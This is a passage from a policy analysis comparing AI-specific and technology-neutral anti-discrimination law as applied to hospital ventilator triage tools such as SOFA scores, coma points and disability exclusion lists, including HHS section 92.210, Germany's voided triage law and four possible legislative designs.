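| Coma points for patients who cannot speak, scored by hand | None | None | None | None | None |
| SOFA's errors by race and age, scored by software | Probably none | Possible | General notice | None | Shorter list of facts |
| Stanford's vaccine formula | None | Possible | Unclear | None | None |
| Robodebt's income averaging | None | Possible | Unclear | None | None |
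| Health-cost tool | Probably high-risk | Possible | General notice | None | Longer list, if a certified record system supplied it |

Two entries for Colorado are unclear because of the law's wording. The exemption for hospitals does not extend to employment decisions, and Stanford's distribution of vaccine to its own staff could count as either employment or health care. For Robodebt, the law covers decisions about public benefits, but its duties fall on a person "doing business in Colorado", which does not clearly describe a government agency. California's entry for Stanford is simpler because the hospital system is a non-profit.

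Like the automatic calculation, Robodebt falls outside the AI Act because officials chose the averaging rule and the computer only carried it out. The European Commission lists AI that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit as high-risk. An agency would have to test a model it trained to spot overpayments and keep people in charge of it, but these requirements would not apply to dividing annual income by 26.

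The health-cost tool is the only entry that the AI Act would probably have covered. The draft guidelines leave out AI that only identifies people who need preventive care, unless its output also prioritises them or excludes others. The American tool automatically enrolled patients who scored above a certain level, so it did more than identify them.

A legal duty would not always have exposed the fault either. Colorado's general notice would have told patients that a hospital used advanced technologies, but not that the tool measured cost instead of illness. A model card that named the tool's target would have been much more useful to a doctor who thought to question it. For SOFA, even the GDPR's right to an explanation would have let a patient learn the six components and the points for each, which were already published, but it would not have produced a comparison of death rates.

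No law in the table imposed any requirements on the exclusion lists, the most explicit of these harms, or on the coma points when a nurse added them up. The federal civil-rights regulation on patient care decision support tools would cover both, because it also applies to paper tools.

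## What happens when the law covers paper and software alike?

Section 92.210 of the federal health department's civil-rights rules applies the same duties to patient care decision support tools whether they are cards, spreadsheets, automatic calculations or learned models. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law. Section 1557 forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money.

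The regulation would have done much less about SOFA's errors by race and age than about Alabama's exclusion list, because its more specific duties depend on a tool's inputs, not on whom the tool disadvantages.

### From triage complaints to a federal rule

The health department (HHS) proposed the regulation in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* in August 2022. Its reasons were research on biased clinical algorithms and the complaints about crisis standards of care, which had led the department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) to work with six states. The proposed text was a single sentence barring providers from discriminating through "the use of clinical algorithms" in their decisions.

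HHS used the term broadly enough to include flowcharts, and it explained how the ban would apply to triage. A hospital could consider a patient's short-term risk of death, but it should not lower a patient's priority for having fewer years to live, or exclude everyone with Down syndrome if the treatment would work for them. On the coma scale, HHS described a person with cerebral palsy who has difficulty speaking, much like patient C, and wrote that hospitals must leave the lasting condition out of the score. HHS also noted research showing that SOFA overestimates Black patients' risk of death, but it only asked the public to suggest remedies.

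Some later accounts present this history as being about AI. Mintz's *OCR, CMS Issue New ACA Section 1557 Final Rule* (2024), a law firm's summary, traces the regulation to possible bias in "states' use of AI" in their crisis standards. But the plans that the disability groups complained about were written documents that staff could apply by hand. A legislator who relied on this summary might expect an AI-specific law to prevent a repeat.

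HHS's final rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), reports that commenters wanted to change the proposal's scope in opposite directions. Some thought "clinical algorithm" was too narrow and wanted it to include every kind of AI and automated system. Others wanted the regulation to cover flowcharts and clinical algorithms but not AI, to limit providers' liability, which would have made it the opposite of an AI-specific law.

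HHS rejected the narrower version and replaced the term with "patient care decision support tool", which it defined as any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions. HHS had intended to cover paper tools from the start, so the new definition mainly made that explicit in the regulation and confirmed that AI was covered too. HHS gives a triage flowchart from a crisis plan as its example of a non-automated tool.

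The definition still excludes tools for billing, scheduling or staffing when they are unrelated to clinical decisions, but it covers an insurer's tool for deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary.

### Three duties

The codified text of section 92.210 has three parts:

1. A general ban. Providers must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools.
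2. A duty to identify. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use "input variables or factors that measure" any of those traits. This duty is ongoing.
3. A duty to mitigate. For each tool they identify in this way, providers must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that its use leads to discrimination.

The general ban has applied since July 2024. HHS gave providers another 300 days to prepare for the other two duties, which made the deadline May 1, 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance*, 2025).

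The duties apply to hospitals, insurers, state agencies and anyone else who runs a health programme with federal money. In the same rulemaking, HHS decided that Medicare payments to providers count as federal money, which the law firm DLA Piper (2024) describes as a first. A doctor's practice that treats Medicare patients is therefore covered even if it gets no other federal funding.

A hospital is responsible for how it uses a tool even if somebody else designed it. Each hospital that copied a state's triage template therefore now has its own duty to check it, which helps with a problem the 2020 settlements left open.

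What counts as a reasonable effort depends on the provider. HHS says OCR may consider the provider's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it, and whether it has a process for evaluating its tools. OCR would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small clinic. A provider does not have to obtain a model's training data. But if it has reason to believe a tool uses one of the traits, it should look for published information or ask the developer.

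The race term in the old kidney formula shows how the duties are meant to work. A hospital could identify it in a few minutes, and HHS suggests mitigating the risk by switching to the newer formula.

Commenters suggested compulsory staff training, annual reports to OCR and notices to patients about suspect tools. HHS called some of these good practice but declined to prescribe particular steps, leaving the choice to providers.

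OCR also declined to make providers tell patients which tools they use, citing the cost and how often providers change tools. Patient C could lose a ventilator because of a coma score and never learn that the score existed. Commenters warned that patients who don't know about a tool cannot complain about it, and OCR replied that it could also open its own reviews. So the Colorado law, despite its exemptions, gives a rejected job applicant a notice and an explanation, which section 92.210 does not give a patient.

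### Which parts of a triage score trigger the duties?

None of SOFA's six inputs measures race, though one of them, creatinine, is correlated with it. HHS says providers do not have to identify every tool that measures a trait indirectly, because there are too many possible indirect measures. It asks them only to "exercise caution" with tools known to use such measures. Since the duty to mitigate covers only the tools that a provider has to identify, providers have no specific duty to reduce the risk of racial discrimination from the creatinine points.

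The duty to identify therefore catches the race term in the kidney formula, which anyone can see by reading it, but misses the creatinine error, which Miller and colleagues needed 111,885 hospital admissions to measure. HHS had a practical reason to draw the line there, because commenters had said that auditing every algorithm was infeasible. Checking the inputs on a card takes minutes, but a small hospital might not have enough deaths in a decade to tell a gap of one percentage point from chance. HHS could include every card, calculator and model partly because it required so little checking of each one.

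The coma points are harder to classify. The speech part of the scale was designed to detect sudden injury or sedation, and for most patients it does, but for patient C, who has never been able to speak, it records only a disability. A hospital could argue that the scale measures disability only indirectly. C's lawyer could reply that HHS named this problem in its 2022 proposal, so no hospital can say it didn't know. The lawyer's argument seems stronger, though the 2022 discussion is an explanation and not part of the regulation.

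If the coma points count, other parts of SOFA might too. Patient E's ten-year kidney disease probably qualifies as a disability, and the creatinine points penalise him for it. E could use that argument whatever his race. But it would not help a Black patient with healthy kidneys and naturally higher creatinine, because that patient has no disability. Taken to its limit, this reading would cover almost every clinical score, because most measure some illness that can last.

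SOFA leaves out age, so the rule doesn't require a hospital using it to do anything about age. Hermsen's formula adds age and predicts deaths better, but a hospital that adopted it would have to identify its use of age and mitigate the risk of discrimination. The burden would probably be light. HHS accepts that age often has a sound clinical purpose, and says a provider may mitigate the risk by showing that the evidence supports using age. Hermsen and colleagues have published such evidence. Still, the hospital would have some paperwork that it could avoid by keeping SOFA, which overstates young patients' risk.

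| Part of a triage protocol | Trait | Duties to identify and mitigate |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama's list of excluded disabilities | Disability | Yes |
| Coma points | Disability | Arguable |
| Creatinine points, for patients with chronic kidney disease | Disability | Arguable |
| Creatinine points, for Black patients with healthy kidneys | Race | No |
| SOFA's omission of age | Age | No |
| Pittsburgh's age tie-breaker | Age | Yes |
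| Hermsen's SOFA plus age | Age | Yes, but the evidence may be enough |

The general ban applies to every row, whether or not the other duties do. C can also rely on a separate section of the same regulations, which requires reasonable modifications for disabled people. Under that section, a hospital would have to adjust C's score unless the change fundamentally altered its programme, and ignoring two points is unlikely to do that.

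HHS's remarks on clinical judgement are harder to apply to triage. In 2022 it warned providers not to let an algorithm replace the clinician's judgement, and in the final rule it criticises flowcharts that screen people out without an individual assessment. But New York and Pittsburgh deliberately took the decision away from the patient's own doctor. A hospital following New York's protocol would need someone to assess patients like C individually before the triage officer sees a number.

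### What remains for a race-neutral score

Most of the regulation has survived its first court challenge. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. In a June 2026 Federal Register notice, HHS listed those parts, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirmed that the rest of the rule remains in force.

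The law on racially discriminatory effects changed a month later. Section 1557 takes its prohibited grounds of discrimination from older laws, including race from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers recipients of federal money. For decades, Title VI regulations banned practices with discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. The Department of Justice (2025) removed the ban on effects from its own regulations that December, and HHS did the same in July 2026.

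*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), by LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, explains that HHS deleted the provision against criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race. HHS also deleted a provision that let funding recipients give special consideration to race to reach groups they had served poorly. The changes took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

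Suppose patient H is Black and has healthy kidneys, but H's usual creatinine level adds one SOFA point, which moves H from red to yellow under New York's protocol.

Before July 2026, H could have complained to OCR that the creatinine points burdened Black patients without good reason. The hospital would have answered that creatinine helps predict death. H could then have pointed to Colorado's modified SOFA, which reduces the effect of creatinine, as a less discriminatory alternative. H could not have taken the effects claim to court under Title VI, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people cannot sue over effects. OCR was therefore the only route for that claim until the July rule closed it.

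H can still claim intentional discrimination, and HHS says OCR will consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intent. For a score like SOFA, this will rarely be enough. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because it harms a group, not merely in spite of the harm. A hospital that read Miller's study and kept SOFA because it came with the hospital's software would probably not be found to have intended discrimination. A hospital that picked a stand-in for race in order to exclude people would be, since HHS treats proxy discrimination as a violation of Section 1557.

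Whether Section 1557 still covers racial effects is unsettled. It may, because the July rule amends only the Title VI regulations, as LeadingAge points out. HHS also wrote, when it proposed section 92.210, that discrimination can result from a correlation between a variable and a protected trait. But if Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, then Section 1557 may forbid no more than that. A patient can sue under Section 1557, so a court could eventually decide. In the meantime, any complaint would go to the office that has just abandoned effects claims under Title VI.

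OCR's director, Paula Stannard, defended the change by saying that the department would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". That fairly describes one possible remedy, since a hospital that raised the cut-offs for Black patients alone, as Miller and colleagues did for their estimates, would be ranking people by race. But a hospital could also reduce the creatinine points for everybody, as Colorado did, without sorting anyone by race. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), which opposed the Justice Department's change, argues that the old rules let communities challenge unequal outcomes without having to prove that anyone intended them. SOFA is a good example, because there is no sign that anyone intended its unequal outcomes.

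Disability claims are stronger. The July rule covers only race, colour and national origin, so C's claim about the coma points survives it. Under the 2022 proposal, a tool that tends to screen out disabled people violates Section 1557 unless its criteria are necessary, and C need not prove that anyone meant harm. The same printed card can therefore expose a hospital to a strong complaint from C and a weak one from H, although the fault in both cases is a point or two that does not help predict survival. C's advantage may not last, because the executive order behind the Title VI changes calls for ending disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

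### Is covering paper only symbolic?

Epstein Becker Green's *HHS Extends the Antidiscrimination Provisions of the Affordable Care Act* calls the word "non-automated" "largely symbolic", because non-automated tools "have largely gone the way of the dodo bird". The law firm thinks HHS mostly wanted to show that its rule did not single out automated systems.

On ordinary days in a large hospital, the record system calculates most scores, so a rule limited to software would cover most of them. Crisis care also relies on written protocols. At least 26 states had plans that used SOFA in 2020, the faults that OCR corrected were in written text, and NICE's frailty flowchart was a document that any ward could print. Such protocols are rarely used outside a crisis, but during one they can determine who gets a ventilator, and a rule that ignored them would miss those decisions.

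The law's wording matters even if every paper card disappears. When hospitals move written rules into software, the result is usually an automated formula, the version that AI laws handle least consistently. Section 92.210 covers both these formulas and ones fitted to data, such as the old kidney equation, whether or not they count as AI. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, by another law firm, describes the covered tools as including AI, clinical algorithms and non-automated tools.

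Neutral wording also prevents evasion. If the law covered only software, a hospital could avoid its duties by printing its model's cut-offs on a card and having a nurse apply them. Under section 92.210, the hospital's duties and the patient's claim would stay the same.

A better reason to call the coverage symbolic is that it has little effect unless somebody enforces it. Tennessee and Alabama changed their plans in 2020, before section 92.210 existed, because the statutes already banned discrimination with any tool. Some commenters opposed the new regulation for that reason, and HHS answered that it would clarify providers' existing obligations. The duties to identify and mitigate go further than the old law because they apply before anyone complains. But OCR judges compliance case by case, and a hospital that never reviewed its triage card may not find out that it broke the rule until a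 shortage arrives.

### A rule about the reasons for refusing treatment

Section 92.210 still applies only when a tool is used. If a doctor with no protocol turned away a person with Down syndrome because the doctor thought such a life was not worth saving, there might be no tool to examine.

In May 2024 the health department issued another rule that applies to the decision itself. The rule implements Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids recipients of federal money from discriminating against disabled people. It covers medical treatment, including the allocation of scarce resources. A hospital may not refuse or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, because it thinks the patient will be a burden on others, or because it believes a disabled person's life is worth less. It may still refuse treatment that is not clinically appropriate for the patient,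 if the best available evidence supports that judgement.

This rule makes the doctor's refusal illegal whether the reason comes from a card, a model or the doctor's own opinion. Alabama's old criteria would also have been hard to defend, because they counted a patient's "social, intellectual, professional" functioning. In July 2026 HHS said its Section 504 regulations remained in place.

A ban on bad reasons works less well when the disadvantage comes from a score rather than from someone's prejudice. C gets two extra points because C said nothing, and the triage officer may believe that they reflect a real risk of death. C would do better to ask for a reasonable modification than to accuse the hospital of stereotyping. The Section 504 rule also does not help H, whose complaint is not about disability.

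### Germany's law on triage decisions

Germany went further and legislated the criteria for the decision. During the pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that they might lose out if intensive care ran short. In 2021 the court ruled that the constitution's ban on disability discrimination required the legislature to protect them. Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act.

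Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes what the section required when an infectious disease had at least partly caused a shortage:

- Doctors could allocate treatment only by the patient's current and short-term chance of survival.
- They could not count disability, age or frailty against a patient.
- They could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.
- Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, had to examine the patient independently and agree.

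The section also set rules for documentation, supervision and notification. The criteria were the same whether a hospital consulted a card or a learned model. In either case, two experienced doctors would have had to examine the patient, and neither could have used a criterion that the law ruled out.

These rules would have changed several decisions under the American protocols. In Pittsburgh, patient B's heart disease adds points because it shortens life, but in Germany it could have counted only if it lowered B's chance of surviving in the short term. C's silence would not have counted, because it is not evidence about survival. The ban on withdrawing treatment would have ruled out New York's reassessments at 48 and 120 hours, which caused most of the losses in the New York City simulation. Those patients would have kept their ventilators, but some people waiting would have gone without.

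The German law's ban on using age also had a drawback, because doctors had to judge short-term survival without one of its better predictors, as Hermsen's data show. Supporters could reply that allowing age would invite doctors to rely on assumptions about old people instead of examining them. The aims of predicting accurately and preventing such assumptions conflict whether a person or a computer makes the prediction.

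The law's criteria were never really tested. Intensive care doctors challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared section 5c void in a decision dated September 23, 2025, and published that November. The official notice in the federal law gazette, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), gives the ground as Article 12(1) of the constitution, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation.

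The court held that the law restricted doctors' occupational freedom, which includes choosing how to treat their patients. Such a restriction is valid only if the legislature has the power to make it, and the federal parliament did not, because the constitution leaves matters to the states unless it assigns them to the federation. Parliament had relied on its power over infectious disease. But the triage rules were not measures to contain or prevent disease, according to a summary by Ärztekammer Nordrhein, a regional medical association. They dealt with what doctors should do once infected patients had filled the wards.

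The court therefore did not decide whether the criteria themselves were constitutional. It rejected the doctors' separate claim about freedom of conscience because they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions. Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to void the law.

The 2021 ruling still stands, so Germany must protect disabled patients but no longer has a federal triage law that does so. According to the Library of Congress, the court mentioned two options. The federal parliament could regulate the contracts between doctors and patients through its general equal-treatment law, though it rejected that approach in 2022. Or each of the sixteen states could pass its own version of section 5c.

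State laws could differ, and a patient's chances might then depend on which state the ambulance was in. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state commissioners for disabled people urged the states to agree on uniform rules immediately.

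## Should the same rules apply to both?

Germany's triage law set the criteria for a decision regardless of what tool the doctors used, while most AI laws depend on the tool used. Lawyers had a similar disagreement about the internet in the 1990s.

### The law of the horse

*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), a talk on internet law by the federal judge Frank Easterbrook, advised lawyers to work out sound general rules and then apply them to computers. He borrowed the phrase "the law of the horse" from a dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school offered no course on it. Courts decide plenty of cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn little about contracts or injuries.

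Easterbrook thought cheap digital copying might justify more prosecutors, but he wrote that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". By that reasoning, the right response to Robodebt was more inspectors, not a separate rule for software. He also expected whatever he knew about computer networks to be out of date within five years, so he saw no point in tailoring the law to them.

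His advice works only if the general rules are good. He admitted that copyright law had not yet adapted to the photocopier, and Alabama's exclusion list stayed in place for ten years under general disability law.

In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that old rules often rely on facts about the physical world that nobody wrote into them. A law against selling pornography to children works in a shop because the shopkeeper can see who is a child. Websites in 1999 had no easy way to check a visitor's age, so the same law achieved much less online. Legislators could change the law or push programmers to change the software.

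Discrimination law similarly relies on victims being able to read a rule when it waits for them to complain. Complainants could read Alabama's exclusion list, but they could not have read a complex model that excluded the same patients. Legislators could require tests of the model's results or records of how developers built it.

Lessig also thought that the new field could teach lawyers something about the old one. This holds in triage, where the outcome tests that complex models need are also the way to measure faults in human-written protocols, such as SOFA's creatinine error.

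### What AI bills imply about human decisions

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* takes up Lessig's idea. Its seventy-five bills, sixty-two in the states and thirteen in Congress, use four methods:

| Method | Example | The same decision without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a use of AI | A Colorado bill would have stopped landlords from setting rents by algorithm | The landlord could set the same rent by hand |
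| Regulate the process | A New Jersey bill would let employees contest a decision that an automated tool produced | Most employees have no such right |
| Restrict the inputs | An early version of an Illinois law would have barred AI from using race to reject job applicants | Disparate-treatment law already bars this |
| Test the outputs | Another New Jersey bill would make employers compare success rates between groups | Disparate-impact law makes similar comparisons |

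Bans and process rules usually give people rights against a machine's decision that they lack against a person's. Restrictions on inputs and tests of outputs mostly extend rules that already apply to people. Only two of the seventy-five bills restricted inputs, although inputs trigger a hospital's specific duties under section 92.210. Of the bills about bias, excluding those that mainly set up commissions, 94% required tests of outputs, 67% required some transparency and 32% required human involvement.

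The chapter warns that the Supreme Court may keep narrowing disparate impact, and it describes two ways to protect these tests. One is to make an exception for AI, because outsiders may be able to examine only a model's results. The other is to strengthen the standard for human decisions as well. The chapter favors the second, because an exception would protect someone rejected by a model better than someone rejected by an equally biased person. It also treats the bills as evidence of what legislators want from discrimination law in general, since legislators writing new rules chose to correct unequal results whether or not anyone had intended them.

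That conclusion goes further than the survey supports. The count includes bills that failed, and a legislator might want models tested because nobody can read them, without wanting the same tests for promotion exams or triage cards.

The exception has also become more useful since the federal health department dropped its ban on racially discriminatory effects under Title VI. If Congress now required outcome tests for AI alone, a Black patient whom a model ranked too low would have a remedy, but Patient H, whom a printed card ranked too low because of creatinine, would have only a weak claim. Someone who wants to protect as many patients as possible might accept that inequality for now, but someone who thinks both patients suffered the same wrong would find it hard to defend.

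### Arguments for one rule

The simplest argument for applying the same rules to both is that similar harms deserve similar remedies. MIT News' *AI in health should be regulated, but don't forget about the algorithms* covers a commentary in the journal NEJM AI, in which researchers at MIT, Boston University and the company Equality AI point out that no regulator oversees the risk scores in doctors' software. They add that 65% of American physicians use such tools every month. Isaac Kohane, the journal's editor, says scores are only as good as the data and variables behind them, and that any score affecting care should meet the same standards as AI.

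Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues reach a similar view in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), drawing on their work with Malta's technology regulator. They would regulate an activity however an organisation carries it out, "even through human operators". For example, an insurer should not discriminate, whether a learned model, an ordinary program or a clerk sets the risk level. Their main example is the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress passed when lenders' manual credit scoring already had a history of discrimination. The Act first covered sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion and age in 1976. Lenders must still obey it when they use software.

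The best reply is that similar harms can need different remedies. In 2022 the US government sued Meta because its algorithms had shown housing adverts for mostly Black areas disproportionately to Black users, and adverts for mostly white areas disproportionately to white users. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 was enough to bring the case. To fix the problem, Meta agreed to build a second piece of software to rebalance who saw the adverts, whereas Alabama only had to disown a document. A general law can ban both harms, but it cannot specify in advance how to repair each one.

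Another argument is that duties on AI alone will push institutions back to untested paper protocols or unaided judgement. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that sorted applications in the 1980s with a program trained on its staff's earlier choices. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the staff had. If an AI law had led the school to switch the program off, the same staff would have gone back to choosing students, with no legal duty to test their choices. In a later article, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that it matters whether critics compare an algorithm with real human decisions or with ideal ones.

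Coleman (2024) argues in *Healthcare AI Regulation*, a paper for a think tank that favours lighter regulation, that faulty AI can injure patients, but so can delaying a better product. Coleman also wants regulators to expect the same demographic representation from medical devices with and without AI.

It is too early to know how often institutions will go back to paper, because the main duties in the EU and Colorado have not started. Hospitals have good reasons to keep their software, including speed and fewer arithmetic errors. Paper may also be the safer choice if nobody has tested the model on similar patients. The argument that institutions will switch is more convincing where switching is easy, as when an employer replaces a ranked list with a spreadsheet that Colorado exempts.

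Advocates of one rule also say that definitions of AI become outdated quickly. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI and did not address general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, negotiators had to add rules for these models. Colorado replaced its definition in 2026, before the first one had taken effect.

Ojanen, by contrast, argues that the EU AI Act would have been badly out of date without special rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy had opposed those rules because they thought such rules would break the Act's neutrality between technologies. This is good evidence that a neutral law can need specific additions, but weaker evidence about human-written protocols, because the dispute was over kinds of AI.

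Neutral definitions also have gaps. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A law about written procedures would not cover a judge who follows such a rule out of habit. It could also give hospitals a reason not to write their procedures down.

### Arguments for separate rules

Learned models bring some risks that a printed card does not, such as rules that nobody can read or that change during use. Requiring every version to be saved makes sense for a model that keeps learning, but it would add almost nothing for a card.

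*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why one wording may not suit both. If a law requires a particular outcome, the test is the same for a person and a machine. If it requires "reasonable care", courts have long judged people by that standard but have not settled what it means for an AI system. The paper suggests that AI should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, but acknowledges that most human activities have no agreed measure of performance. Performance in triage is easier to measure than in most activities, because researchers can count who survived.

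These risks justify extra duties for models but do not justify exempting the card. Someone worried that a model's rule will change unnoticed can require a record of each version and still require a comparison of death rates for SOFA.

A related argument is that documentation duties make little sense for a flowchart. The federal list of facts for predictive tools has thirty-one items, many about training data and accuracy tests. The START protocol for disaster victims has no training data, so a rescue service would leave much of the form blank. But a few of the questions are worth asking about any score, such as what it was designed for, which patients it has been tested on, and when it was last reviewed. For SOFA in 2020, the answers would have shown that triage plans relied on an old score designed for another purpose. A doctor could read that in a minute and learn more from it than from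 a list of inputs.

Regulators also have limited staff. Colorado budgeted for two-fifths of an employee to enforce its new law. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved nearly 1,000 AI-enabled devices by October 2024. Maia Hightower, who co-wrote the NEJM AI commentary, told MIT News that scoring tools in medical records are hard to regulate because there are so many of them, though she still thinks regulation is necessary. Researchers whose work TechTarget reported argue that central regulation alone cannot handle even clinical AI, because there is so much of it, the underlying data change, and results depend on how each hospital uses a tool.

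The usual alternative is to leave the work to hospitals. The Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) notes that recommendations from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, put most of the burden of compliance on individual facilities. The bioethicist I. Glenn Cohen told the Gazette that evaluating and monitoring AI can cost so much that only some hospitals can afford it.

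Limited testing capacity is a good reason to start with the tools that affect the most people, but whether a tool is software or paper is a poor guide to how many people it affects. Many states planned to use SOFA, so in a national shortage one test of it would have covered more patients than a test of a model bought by a single hospital.

The most serious practical objection is that rules for every procedure would be vast in scope, since shops, schools and charities all use checklists. Ellul and colleagues raise this objection and answer that most manual processes need no regulation, just as most software, such as a program that recommends films, needs none. They would leave technology audits voluntary unless a sector's authority requires them, as Malta's health authority did for the country's COVID-19 tracing app.

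Zuiderveen Borgesius also prefers rules for particular sectors, because an algorithm that plays chess and one that predicts crime have almost nothing in common. He asks what each sector's existing rules are for, what risks algorithms bring to the sector, and whether those risks undermine the purpose of the rules. For example, insurance law has to protect the pooling of risk, and criminal law has to protect the presumption of innocence.

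He wrote these questions for AI, but they also suit a triage card. Whether a card or a model does the scoring, the existing rules are meant to save lives without treating some lives as worth less, and a scoring error can kill someone before an appeal is over. That risk makes the case for checking the score beforehand stronger than it is in credit or hiring.

Sector rules work less well for tools that are used in several sectors. A hospital, a bank and a welfare office might all use the same language model, and three regulators would then have to study it separately. This is a reason for shared technical rules for such models, alongside each sector's rules for decisions.

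A final argument for specific rules is that they keep more of the important choices with elected legislators. Neutral laws have to use broad words, and Ojanen points out that this leaves those choices to agencies, courts and private standards bodies. Section 92.210, for example, requires "reasonable efforts", and the Office for Civil Rights decides what counts. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, whom Ojanen cites, prefers technology-specific laws because they force legislators to reconsider the subject when the technology changes. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, could give a neutral law some of the same benefit. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests combining broad statutes with guidance that regulators can amend more easily, as long as elected officials can hold those regulators to account.

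### Four designs for a ventilator law

These arguments lead to at least four possible laws:

1. AI only. The law covers learned models and nothing else.
2. All automation. It also covers fixed formulas that a computer applies.
3. Formal procedures. It covers any written or automated procedure above a threshold of stakes and scale.
4. Layered duties. A ban on discrimination covers every decision, and any procedure that can deny someone life-saving care needs a review of its wording. Any score needs a test of its outcomes. Only learned models need technical records, such as the training data, the outcome they predict and each version of the rule.

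To compare the laws' scope, the table assumes that the first three require the same work on whatever they cover: a review of the wording, a comparison of outcomes between groups, and an explanation to people who lose out. It shows which documented faults in ventilator triage each law would probably have caught.

| Fault | AI only | All automation | Formal procedures | Layered duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
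| Alabama's and Tennessee's exclusion lists | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coma points for patients who cannot speak | No | Only if software adds the points | Yes | Yes |
| SOFA's errors by race and age | No | Only if software adds the points | Yes | Yes |
| New York's reassessment timetable | No | Only if software applies it | Only if the test covers the whole protocol | Only if the test covers the whole protocol |
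| Teams that rank the same patients differently | No | No | Only with practice exercises | Only with practice exercises |
| A doctor with no protocol who refuses a disabled patient out of prejudice | No | No | No | Yes, if the patient can prove it |

### AI only

A law limited to learned models would have caught none of these faults, because neither the New York nor the Pittsburgh protocol was learned from data. Hospitals could have triaged with either one without meeting any of the law's requirements. The law would be more useful for the health-cost tool, which predicted spending instead of illness.

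In an emergency, such a law would mostly affect a hospital that wanted to switch from its card to a model. Some delay could be sensible, since a model trained before a new disease appeared might predict badly for patients who have it. But during the delay, the hospital would keep using a card that nobody had to test.

### All automation

If the law extended to fixed formulas, it would cover SOFA whenever the record system adds up the points. Such a law would also have covered Stanford's vaccine formula and Robodebt. It would cost more, because record systems contain so many calculators.

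A rule that covers only software can treat the same patient differently during a surge. Suppose a hospital uses its record system on the main wards and opens an overflow ward in a conference centre, where nurses use printed cards. Patient H would score 8 and wait behind the red patients in either place, but the hospital must have tested the score and must explain it to H only if H is on a main ward. A hospital could also avoid both duties by using cards everywhere.

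Explanations may also come too late. Colorado's law allows thirty days to provide one, twice as long as rationing lasted in the New York City simulation. An explanation that late would not help H, though it could help H's family complain.

### Formal procedures above a threshold

A law that covers written protocols can address every fault in them, but its threshold is hard to set. Suppose it applies to any procedure that can deny someone life-saving care, a home or a month's income, and that an organisation uses for more than 1,000 people a year. A ventilator protocol would fall below that threshold in a normal year, when it applies to nobody. The hospital system in the New York City simulation would have fallen below it even at the height of the pandemic, because the simulation involved only 674 patients.

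The law would therefore have to count the people a protocol would affect if officials activated it, across all the hospitals that use the same template. Alabama's criteria would then easily exceed the 1,000-person threshold, and the state could do one review for all the hospitals. If the law didn't combine counts, a large employer could also split its hiring checklist into ten slightly different versions to keep each one under the threshold.

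The time required depends on what kind of review each procedure needs. Suppose a hospital has 40 procedures above the threshold. If reviewing the wording of each one takes a day, one person can finish in eight weeks. If comparing outcomes for each one takes three weeks, one person would need 120 weeks, or more than two years.

The hospital has too few patients to detect small errors by doing the comparison alone. Miller and colleagues found a gap of about one percentage point between the death rates of Black and white patients in New York's red band. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 3,000 Black patients in the band and several times as many white patients. The hospitals in that study averaged about 58 Black patients in the band per year, so one working alone would need to collect records for about 50 years.

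Requiring the same outcome test of every procedure also makes little sense for Alabama's exclusion list. A person can see what is wrong with the list by reading it, and hospitals rarely have survival data on patients they turned away. Such a law would create a lot of pointless work or, if legislators weakened the duties to make them bearable, end up close to section 92.210.

### Layered duties

The layered design is meant to match each duty to the kind of fault it can find. Somebody reads the exclusion list, and a researcher tests the score. A triage card would not need a record of training data. The design costs more than an AI-only law but less than imposing full duties on every procedure. Most of the extra cost comes from the outcome tests.

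Many hospitals use the same few scores, so a public body could run each test once on their pooled records. If 1,000 hospitals each spent three weeks testing SOFA, they would use nearly 60 years of staff time, and most would learn nothing reliable. One team with all their records might take a few months. Legislators could add pooled testing to any of the other designs, but an AI-only law would not apply it to SOFA.

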